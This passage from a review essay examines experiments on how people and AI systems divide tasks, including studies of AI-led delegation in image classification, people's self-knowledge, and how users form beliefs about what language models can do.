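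In the remaining experiment, from January 2021, Fügener and colleagues tested the AI by reducing the resolution of all 100 pictures, which made them blurrier than the images it had learned from. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People working alone got 48%, and those who could delegate got 51% but handed over only 7.6% of the pictures.

AI-led delegation reached about 63% accuracy with the threshold at 0.50. Fügener and colleagues chose that threshold by testing the whole range on the same data, so 63% is a slight overestimate, but delegation at any threshold below 0.95 was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The AI's scores were therefore still useful after its accuracy had dropped by 23 points. As before, the researchers combined the answers afterwards.

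Blur is only one way for a picture to be unfamiliar, and the AI still saw the same kinds of object with the same set of labels. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), which proposes a way for people and AI to work together on drug discovery, cites the finding that AI has a high level of metaknowledge. But it cautions that AI can make overconfident predictions when people apply it without careful consideration, and that standard neural networks have no mechanism for estimating their own certainty. On that view, the classifier's good scores came from one well-trained system on suitable pictures, and a developer can't assume the same scores with other systems or other pictures.

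### How much people knew about themselves

The claim that people lack metaknowledge is too strong for the data. Fügener and colleagues calculated how often people in the group without a rule were right about the pictures they kept, at each level of certainty they reported.

| Reported certainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

If people knew nothing about their own chances, these four numbers would be about equal. The pattern also fits the wider psychology research that *Knowing (Not) to Know* reviews. In that research, people's confidence tracks their performance imperfectly but better than chance, and people anticipate many of their own errors without feedback.

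This self-knowledge also improved their delegation, as a calculation that Fügener and colleagues did not make can show. Suppose the workers under the enforced rule had handed over the same share of pictures at random. Their expected accuracy would have been

$$0.665 \times 71.7\% + 0.335 \times 77.0\% \approx 73.5\%$$

They scored 77.5%, so choosing which pictures to hand over added about four points. That gain is approximate because the 71.7% comes from a different sample, the people who worked alone in 2018.

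The omitted 2019 experiment allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers randomly chose which workers could delegate. Among workers who got no feedback, those who couldn't delegate scored 71.1%, while those who could handed over 18.7% of the pictures to the AI and scored 76.5%. If they had picked the same share of pictures at random, they would have scored about 72.2%, assuming the AI was as accurate on those pictures as it was overall (77%). Random delegation would have reached 76.5% only if the AI had been right on every picture it was given.

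People still gained less from delegation than the AI did. Under the enforced rule, they gained 5.8 of the 18.2 points available to them, or about a third, though this figure again comes from comparing two samples. The AI, using its own rule, gained over three quarters of the points available to it.

The averages also somewhat understate how well the typical worker did, because a few careless workers pull them down. Under the enforced rule, one worker scored 14%, barely better than the 10% expected from random clicking. The median was 74% without the option to delegate, 80% when workers had heard the rule, and 79% when the software enforced it, so with either form of the rule most workers beat the AI's 77%. AI-led delegation protects against careless workers because the AI answers around 70 of the 100 pictures itself. That helps an employer, but it has little to do with whether people or the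 AI better judge what they know.

### What the flat line means

Fügener and colleagues' best evidence is the flat line for hard pictures. The figures above are consistent with it, because people could do well overall just by telling easy pictures from hard ones. But the line shows averages over many people, while metaknowledge is a particular person's ability to tell whether she will get a particular picture right.

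Suppose 20% of people get one picture right and 60% get another. On the harder picture, those who are right report an average certainty of 3.5 and those who are wrong report 2.75. On the easier one, the averages are 3.5 and 2.0. The overall average is then 2.9 for both pictures, which gives a flat line, even though on each picture the people who are right feel surer than the people who are wrong. This could happen if some pictures have a tempting wrong answer that makes most people overconfident.

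The line would also be flat if nobody had any self-knowledge on hard pictures, so we can't decide between the two explanations from the averages. Knowing the accuracy at each level of certainty for just the 41 hard pictures would bring us much closer to deciding.

Splitting the pictures at 70% could be only part of the reason no relationship appeared among the hard ones. A trend is harder to detect over part of a range, and 41 pictures is not many. But the hard pictures cover accuracies from 0 to 70%, a wider range than the easy ones, and in the group without a rule, the margin of error excludes a slope even a third as steep as the one for easy pictures.

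The delegation result depends slightly on how many pictures are classed as hard. In 2019, Fügener and colleagues classed 40 pictures as hard in this experiment, and people who had heard the rule delegated the hardest of them somewhat more often, though the trend was only marginally significant. In the later manuscript, with 41 hard pictures, the trend was weaker and not significant.

The strongest evidence that people misjudge what they know seems to be how many hard pictures they kept. By the regression lines, about a fifth of the workers without a rule handed over a picture that half of people get wrong, and only just over half did under either version of the rule. When the rule was enforced, everyone who kept such a picture had rated their certainty as 4. If they reported their certainty honestly, many of them must have been sure and wrong.

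Some of those errors may be due more to ImageNet's labels than to the workers. If a photograph shows two objects, only one label counts as correct, so someone can be sure of what she sees and still choose the other label. The AI had learned from ImageNet's labels, so its scores could reflect these conventions, while the workers had only the example pictures to guide them.

### Was the comparison fair?

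The AI's scores could distinguish a 75% chance from a 99% chance, while the workers had only four levels of certainty to choose from. Under the enforced rule, the workers gave the top rating to two thirds of the pictures, so there was no way to tell which of those were near-certain and which were only probable. A percentage scale might have allowed a better cut-off, if people can use one.

Fügener and colleagues also based the AI's threshold on people's measured accuracy on the same 100 pictures, information that a company introducing an AI would rarely have. This advantage probably made little difference, because a wide range of thresholds worked and the workers likewise knew the AI's accuracy.

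A bigger imbalance is that the researchers designed the AI's rule and a computer applied it without exception, whereas people in the first experiment had to invent their own. The 13-point gap between the two kinds of delegation in that experiment therefore reflects differences in strategy as well as self-knowledge. Comparing AI-led delegation with the enforced human rule removes most of the difference in strategy and still leaves a large gap of 9.5 points. This is the better estimate of the asymmetry, although it compares workers from two experiments.

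### Whether people were reluctant

Fügener and colleagues' other conclusion, that people did not mind using the AI, looks less secure than the finding about self-knowledge. People without a rule kept many pictures that they rated 1, 2 or 3, and they were right on only 43% to 68% of those, although they knew that the AI was right on 77% of pictures overall. Their ratings were good enough to suggest that delegating those pictures would improve their accuracy. Delegating everything would have raised their overall accuracy slightly, from 74.8% to 77.0%.

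Poor self-knowledge can't explain this. Either the participants had not thought of the rule, or they preferred to answer for themselves. The jump in delegation after the explanation suggests they had not thought of it, but some may have followed the advice because it came from the people paying them.

Results under the enforced rule hint at the second. For a picture that half of people get wrong, average certainty was about 3.2 when a low rating automatically sent the picture to the AI, and 2.8 when people chose for themselves. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some workers inflated their ratings to avoid automatic delegation. The overall effect can't have been large, since the software still sent the AI about as many pictures as people delegated voluntarily after hearing the rule.

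*Enhancing AI Use*, a later delegation experiment, puts more emphasis on people's reluctance to delegate. It says that people often delegate too rarely, as well as delegating the wrong tasks, and presents better information about the AI as a way to reduce "unwarranted algorithm aversion". Its appendix reports that participants with a stronger need for control delegated less, and those with more trust in the AI delegated more. These are correlations, so trust might partly result from delegating rather than cause it. Still, it seems likely that people both delegate too rarely and choose the wrong tasks to delegate.

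### Specialists and control

Fügener and colleagues chose a task that needs no training because they wanted results that would carry over to other work. They accept that the effect could be stronger or weaker in specialised settings, and they make no claim about absolute numbers, such as how many tasks people in general would delegate. They doubt that expertise would fix poor metaknowledge, citing research in which training improved it only minimally and a study of physicians suggesting that trained experts can have even less of it than novices. They are more hopeful about long-term debriefing like that given to airline pilots, but none of their experiments tested it.

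They also acknowledge that AI-led delegation costs people control, since the AI decides when to ask for help. They suggest a positive view of this, in which the AI works like an assistant who handles the dull pictures and leaves people the interesting ones. In 2019, Fügener and colleagues asked more bluntly whether people would be keeping their jobs by accepting a lower place in the hierarchy. They also thought that AI-led delegation was not yet an option for critical medical decisions, where culture and ethics require a person to be responsible.

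The experiments provide no evidence on which reading is right, because the workers whose answers were used in the AI-led results classified all 100 pictures, including the dull ones, and no AI gave them orders.

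## Later experiments on delegation and on teaching people to delegate

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people only the pictures that the AI delegated to them, a condition that the 2022 experiments did not include. Other researchers let people decide what to delegate and tried to improve those decisions by correcting people's self-assessments, teaching them about AI or making them plan.

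### Working on what the AI passes on

Hemmer and colleagues used 1,200 distorted ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. One part of their AI classified the picture, and another part, trained on crowd workers' past answers, estimated whether a person would classify it correctly. The AI passed a picture to a person if this estimate was higher than its confidence in its own answer. This is the exact rule from learning to defer, with estimates in place of true chances. The 2022 classifier only compared its confidence with people's average accuracy, and had no information about which pictures people find easy.

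The 196 participants classified 20 pictures each. One group knew that the AI had delegated their pictures to them, and also saw five pictures that the AI had already labelled. Another group received pictures from the same delegated set but heard nothing about an AI. A control group received random pictures from the whole test set.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Belief in own ability (1–7) |
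|---|---|---|---|
| Passed-on pictures, told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Passed-on pictures, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random pictures | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

On its own, the AI would have got 60% of the passed-on pictures right and 75.8% of the whole test set. The AI and the people who knew about it together got 80.0% right. These figures imply that the AI passed on about one picture in six and was right on about 79% of those it kept. The 2022 classifier was right on 98.6% of the pictures it kept, which helps explain why the gain over the AI alone was ten points in that experiment and four in this one.

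People did better and enjoyed the work more mainly because they got pictures that suited them. Hemmer and colleagues draw the same conclusion, because telling people about the AI made no difference. They also argue that people performed better because they felt more capable, but the evidence for this is weak. In their regression, feeling capable accounts for about half a picture of the 3.4-picture advantage. They also asked people how capable they felt after the 20 pictures, so people may have felt capable because the pictures had been easy. Feeling capable accounts for nearly all of the difference in satisfaction, but one of the three satisfaction questions was about people's satisfaction with their own performance.

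The experiment doesn't settle whether people concentrate differently when they see only the leftover pictures. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare people's accuracy on those pictures with and without the others mixed in.

The 2022 classifier used a cruder rule to choose which pictures to pass on to people. It passed on between 26 and 31, and the published totals imply that people got only 54% to 61% of them right, compared with 72% of all the pictures. These pictures were hard for everyone, so someone who received nothing else would get about two in five wrong and would probably feel less capable and less satisfied, the reverse of what Hemmer and colleagues found. Whether people enjoy the work an AI leaves them therefore seems to depend on whether the developer has taken their strengths into account. A ten-minute experiment also can't show how weeks of such work would affect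 people. Hemmer and colleagues expect that people who find a task meaningful may resent an AI that takes it away.

### Correcting people's view of themselves

People who overrate themselves keep too many tasks for themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied this overestimation in people who receive advice from an AI. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions about short passages, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI answered four of every six questions correctly. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

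The 101 participants who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who estimated it correctly. The overestimators also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%. He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves under-use the AI.

Some of this pattern would appear even if overconfidence had no effect on anyone's behaviour. The researchers classed people as overestimating if their estimate was higher than their score. Anyone who rejected good advice, for whatever reason, scored lower and so was more likely to be classed as overestimating. With only six questions, a single unlucky guess could change someone's group.

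The same problem makes it hard to tell what effect their tutorial had. Half of the participants worked through four more questions and were shown the correct answers, with explanations of their mistakes. All participants then answered six final questions. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated their score, a change that could be due to chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated it.

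He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators think they were better than the AI. But people selected for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to average the next time, even without a tutorial. Both groups' scores moved towards the experiment's average of 57%, and the same effect may explain why their estimates improved. A fair test would compare these people with similar people who had no tutorial. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no reliable difference in accuracy or in how often people followed the AI on the final six questions.

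So there is little sign that the tutorial improved people's choices about when to use the AI, or reliably changed how much they used it. This isn't very surprising, even if the tutorial did correct their estimates, because a person who learns that she got three questions right out of six, rather than four, still doesn't know which three. Feedback on individual pictures does identify particular mistakes, but it didn't improve delegation in the 2022 study either.

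He and colleagues recommend tutorials that show the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. In their tutorial, the AI was right on only two questions out of four, worse than its usual two in three, which might have discouraged some people from taking good advice. He, Song and colleagues (2023) had a similar aim in developing a method of assigning tasks, and report that it helps people understand both the AI's capability and their own.

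### Teaching people about the AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, Pinski (2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the choice of tasks. Pinski ran it with Martin Adam and Alexander Benlian, and they published it in 2023. The 111 participants classified difficult pictures and could delegate them to an AI. One group first received training in "AI knowledge", which Pinski defines to include what both people and AI can and cannot do. The researchers also measured how well participants thought the work suited a person and how well it suited an AI.

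Trained participants acted more consistently on these judgements, delegating more when they thought the work suited the AI and less when they thought it suited a person. The pairs also performed better. Of all the attempts to teach delegation, this one is the most likely to have improved people's choice of tasks and not just the number they delegated.

However, the training improved control, meaning how well people acted on their judgements. It may not have made the judgements themselves more accurate, which would be an improvement in monitoring. Acting on their judgements more effectively could only have raised performance if those judgements were already somewhat accurate. That fits the 2022 data, in which people's certainty ratings clearly separated easy pictures from hard ones, but people without a rule often failed to act on their certainty. The training covered both AI and people, so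 it is also unclear which part helped.

The training also made participants less inclined to keep using the AI. This might be a sensible reaction to learning where AI fails, but it isn't inevitable. In another of Pinski's experiments, a learning app called AiLingo made people's attitudes towards AI more positive.

People who know more about AI don't always judge themselves more accurately. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, cite research by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people with greater AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* appears to describe the same research. It reports that people who used tools like ChatGPT on logic tests scored higher than people working alone, but substantially overestimated how well they had done. They were judging work done with an AI's help,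 which is harder to judge than their own unaided ability. The link with AI literacy is also a correlation, so it doesn't contradict Pinski's result.

Another option is to give people information about the AI while they work. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) tested this with 560 participants in *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*. Some participants saw the AI's certainty score, some saw the outcome of their decisions, some saw both and some saw neither. They report that showing both can improve performance, delegation and trust.

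There is good reason to expect this to work. A certainty score indicates the AI's chance of success, which is half of what the exact rule needs, and the person learns from outcomes how often the AI is right at a given score. She could even ignore her own ability and hand over whatever the AI is sure about. With the 2022 classifier, someone who did this for every picture with a score of at least 0.717 would have reproduced the AI-led result exactly.

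This remedy could therefore help people choose which tasks to delegate by letting them use the AI's metaknowledge, without improving their own. To test whether people chose better, their performance has to be compared with random delegation of the same number of tasks. Better performance alone isn't enough evidence, because if the AI is more accurate than they are, people who trust it more will delegate more and do better even if they pick tasks at random.

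The quality of the score also matters. Chatbot users usually see no score, so the developer would have to show them a number or match the AI's wording to its confidence.

### Planning before handing over

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 knowledge workers write two briefs with GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model. One brief was about whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and the other about introducing hybrid work at a large client.

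For the first brief, about half of the workers had to plan before the AI would write a draft. They used on-screen panels to enter their message, their reader, what they wanted the reader to do and how much depth they needed. More panels then offered ways to analyse the problem, structures for the brief and issues to address. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. Workers who had planned scored 0.09 points higher on the first brief and 0.07 higher on the second, both small but statistically reliable differences. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, gave planners a much larger advantage, 0.44 and 0.43 points. The raters saw the original formatting, while the AI judge was given plain text. Since the planned briefs had more visible headings, formatting may explain part of the difference between the human and AI results.

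Workers who planned with the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, though there was no such difference on the second. The workers with panels produced better work but found the AI less helpful and felt less in control of it, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys might well remove the panels.

This experiment didn't test which tasks people hand over, because everyone wrote both briefs with the AI. The closest proxy for how much they handed over is the share of workers who pasted in the task description as their prompt for the second brief. That was 37% of those who had planned the first one and 44% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had planned wrote clearer prompts on average, with better-defined goals and more of the work broken into steps. The panels taught people the useful skill of briefing an AI, which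 is different from knowing what to give it.

### Why most experiments test advice

Pairing a person with an AI is worthwhile if the two together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this standard in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Drawing on that work, Tsim and Gutoreva write that people and AI have rarely met the standard, particularly on decisions where the person already does most of the work. In June 2026, they named Riedl and Weidmann (2025) as a recent exception.

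The experiments described so far match that pattern only when a person has the last word.

| Experiment | Who decided | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | Person, without seeing answers | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| 2022 study, enforced rule | Software, from the person's certainty | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| 2022 study | AI | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | AI | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| He and colleagues | Person, after seeing the AI's answer | 66.7% | 56.9% |

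Only the AI-led pairs clearly beat the AI, though the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable because the tasks differ. A person who receives advice can reject a correct answer, and a person who delegates can keep a task she will fail. When the AI delegates, she can make neither mistake on the tasks it keeps.

Most studies in the meta-analysis tested advice, so its result provides little evidence about AI-led delegation. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), most earlier research on trust and reliance also studied people who made the final decision, with an AI's help, on tasks that researchers selected.

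The reason is partly practical. Hospitals and airlines want a person to be responsible for the outcome, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* that people must keep the final authority in such settings. Researchers who want to help these organisations therefore study the arrangement they would allow.

Advice is also easier to analyse than delegation. If a participant answers, sees the AI's answer and answers again, the researcher can tell whether each change improved the answer. If she delegates the task, the researcher has no record of what she would have answered, so can't tell whether delegating it was a mistake and has to compare groups of people instead.

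Many computer scientists who work on AI-led delegation train a model to pass some cases to people, then look up people's answers to those cases in an existing dataset instead of running an experiment. In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues knew of only two earlier behavioural experiments on AI-led delegation, one of them the 2022 study. Reviews of experiments with people tend to miss the studies that rely on existing datasets. Wang and colleagues, for example, reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents but didn't search technical conferences, because many papers there lacked real participants.

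### From pictures to open-ended work

In the picture experiments, researchers divided the work into equal pieces. Each picture had one correct label, and people could delegate it with a click. Such experiments are a good test of whether people can tell which tasks they will fail, because researchers can count how many of the delegated pictures people would have mislabeled and compare that number with the result of random delegation.

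Unlike a participant in a picture experiment, an insurance analyst has to decide where part of a report begins and ends, and explain what she wants, before she can delegate it. The workers who planned their first brief spent almost 12 extra minutes on it. If explaining a task takes longer than doing it, she may be right to keep it even if the AI would do it better, though that choice would count as a mistake in a picture experiment.

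Someone who delegates to an AI can also read what it produces, then revise it or start again. A bad choice may then waste some time without ruining the task, so the picture experiments may exaggerate the harm of poor self-knowledge. But this only helps if the person can recognise bad work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, people who were more comfortable delegating were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), although graders found it no more valid or complete. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can be satisfied with their delegation without having delegated well.

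Judging open-ended work is difficult for researchers too. Kewenig and colleagues' AI judge and human raters agreed only moderately on the same briefs, with an agreement score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Because such measurements are noisy, an experiment that uses them needs far more people than one that uses pictures with known labels to detect the same improvement in delegation.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that the results of delegation may reflect how well the tasks suit the AI rather than the quality of people's decisions. Someone who delegates everything will look like an excellent delegator if most of her tasks are ones that AI does well.

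People may also care about more than the result. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who publish text that an AI wrote for them feel less ownership of it. A worker who earns five cents for a correct image label, whoever supplies it, has little reason to feel ownership of the label.

The workers in the 2022 study also knew from the start that the AI was right on 77% of the pictures. Nobody can give the analyst such a figure for letters that refuse a claim, so she has to work out for herself how good the AI is at them.

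## Experiments on what people believe an AI can do

A person deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI needs some idea of the AI's chance of success as well as her own. Most users have to estimate the AI's chance from what they have heard about AI, the explanations it gives, and the successes and failures they have seen.

### Expectations before any evidence

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 crowd workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose human and AI partners with about the same accuracy. Workers who never saw their partner's results rated a human partner 0.8 points above themselves, on average, and an AI partner 3.0 points above.

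The other workers saw their partner's actual score after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, workers with an accurate partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

Workers also expected the AI to be about equally good at every topic. If they thought it was good at one, they tended to think it was good at the others, much more than they did with a human partner. Their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the overall average, even after 16 rounds of feedback.

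This expectation may be reasonable, since a single language model may well perform more evenly across trivia topics than a person does. It was wrong here partly because Kelly and colleagues chose a model for each topic to match the human partners' scores. But the mistake is harmful for someone dividing a list of tasks, because dividing it well requires knowing where the AI is weak. Knowing the AI's average performance is only enough to decide whether to hand over the whole list.

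Expectations also depend on who is using the AI. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants rated their general trust in automation on a five-point scale. For each extra point of trust, participants initially estimated the AI's accuracy to be about eight percentage points higher.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanation when its answer is wrong. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions. The researchers also computed each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see.

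| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
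| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Readers who saw the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to whether the same answers were right, so the explanations left out information that the models had.

Readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Some of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions. To get an even spread of model confidence, they included far more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who had an accurate impression of the model from ordinary use would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling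 right answers from wrong ones, though, because the models' confidence was a good guide to which of the same answers were right.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty in about nine words. AUROC was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers treated length as a sign of quality. They also suspect that training models on people's preferences makes this worse, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

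A much smaller study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found a similar pattern when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so it could mislead participants as easily as inform them.

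To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. For these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the table shows.

The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was still 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with the usual explanations. No participant used a system whose wording was always honest, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on such a system or would stop noticing the wording over time.

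Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, even when the wording was honest. They answered after seeing the model's choice and gave the same answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. On questions where they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

The problem was that the readers didn't know the subjects, and each question had four options, so learning that the model's choice was doubtful still left three others. If the model honestly gives its answer a 40% chance of being right, and a reader would have a 35% chance on her own, she should accept its answer even though it is probably wrong. A better estimate of the AI's chance of success changes the decision only if someone else has a higher chance. Honest wording would be more useful to a reader who could look the answer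 up or ask a specialist, which wasn't part of this experiment.

### From one answer to the next question

Before delegating a new task, a person has no explanation to read, so they can only generalise from what the AI did before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements to find out how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, maths and logic puzzles.

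For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. BERT eventually predicted whether people would revise their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways, which depend on what the two questions are about. BERT also predicted that people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one.

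People can reasonably infer from a model's correct answer that it can do a related task, and still be wrong. Participants who saw a model correctly work out how much people save from extra income became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered the savings question correctly but failed at the arithmetic. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a soccer puzzle, but failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

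### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use this to show that improving a model can reduce its accuracy in use. Let $t(x,f)$ be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of the questions people give to *f* that are *x*. The model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x,f)$$

In a standard benchmark, every model gets the same questions. If model A correctly answers every question that model B does, A can't score lower. In ordinary use, *h* depends on the model, because people give different questions to a model they think is more capable.

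The theorem covers any such pair of models, as long as each gets at least one question right and at least one wrong. People can always choose questions in a way that makes B more accurate in use than A, because they could give B only a question it gets right and A only a question it gets wrong. The theorem establishes that the reversal is possible but does not establish how often it happens.

Their example makes this more plausible. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first model is only good for arithmetic, but she sees the second solve an advanced problem and assumes it can do all of mathematics. If she has ten questions of each kind, she gives the first model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers them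 all correctly. She gives the second model all 30, and it answers 20 correctly, an accuracy of 67%.

Whether she is worse off with the second model depends on what she would have done with the other questions. The second model gave her 20 correct answers and the first gave her only ten. If she could not have done any calculus herself and can easily spot a wrong answer, she has gained ten correct answers with little trouble. But if she could have done the calculus, she has lost ten correct answers by trusting the second model.

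Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models on how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, scored best when trusting a wrong answer counted as much as doubting a right one. It scored worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. This second result is weak evidence because the eight scores were all between 0.379 and 0.392. The calculation also used beliefs predicted by BERT, not the beliefs of people choosing what to give each model.

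GPT-4 was a leading model at the time but is now far behind, so we can't infer from its place in that ranking how well people's expectations fit current models. The theorem still applies to any model that makes some mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the abilities of current systems remain "jagged", varying widely between tasks and contexts.

Later theoretical work addresses the same problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one request correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, and argues that such a model can be good on average yet hard to use productively. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers workers who see strong benchmark results and expect similar gains on untested tasks. Neither paper removes the need for a new survey that uses current models.

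### Using human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for some of these mistaken inferences. People assume that what is hard for a person is also hard for an AI. In their model, the difficulty that someone expects a task *t* to have for an AI is

$$\tilde{\delta}_{AI}(t) = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}}(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{AI}(t)$$

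where $\delta_{\text{human}}$ and $\delta_{AI}$ are the task's real difficulty for people and for the AI. If λ is 0, she judges the AI's difficulties correctly, and if it is 1, she treats the AI as though it were a person.

One experiment used 414 school maths questions. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, and it was about as accurate on questions that people find hard as on those they find easy. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% was close to its actual score, but they overestimated its accuracy on the easiest questions and underestimated it on the hardest.

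Participants expected ChatGPT to beat a random person at every level of difficulty, but people did better on the easiest questions. This error matters most for dividing work, because anyone acting on these beliefs would have given the AI easy questions that people answer better.

Projection also affects what people learn from the AI's results. If a student solves a very hard problem, a teacher can reasonably infer that she would solve most easier ones, and a mistake on a very easy problem suggests that she would struggle with harder ones. Participants applied the same logic to ChatGPT. Seeing it solve one of the hardest questions raised their estimates by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy question lowered them by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Neither distinction was justified, because ChatGPT's accuracy barely depended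 on how hard a question was for people.

Independent evidence suggests that people and AI find different things hard. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared people's confidence with an image classifier's on ten randomly chosen photographs. The classifier had low confidence on two photographs where people reported medium to high confidence, though ten photographs are only enough to illustrate the difference. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that we should expect this mismatch, because current AI lacks many of the mental processes behind human performance and we base our intuitions about which abilities go together on people.

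Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction outside mathematics, in a study of Dewey, a chatbot that advises parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. One group saw useless answers that a person might have given after misunderstanding the question, and the other saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would have given. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is not. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. The strange mistakes therefore put people off a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful.

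A more recent experiment did not find the effect it was designed to detect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

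People who saw more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who saw errors on simple diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who saw errors on complex ones, which could easily be chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of around three cents, about as much as bids fell with two additional errors, so it doesn't show that people ignore difficulty.

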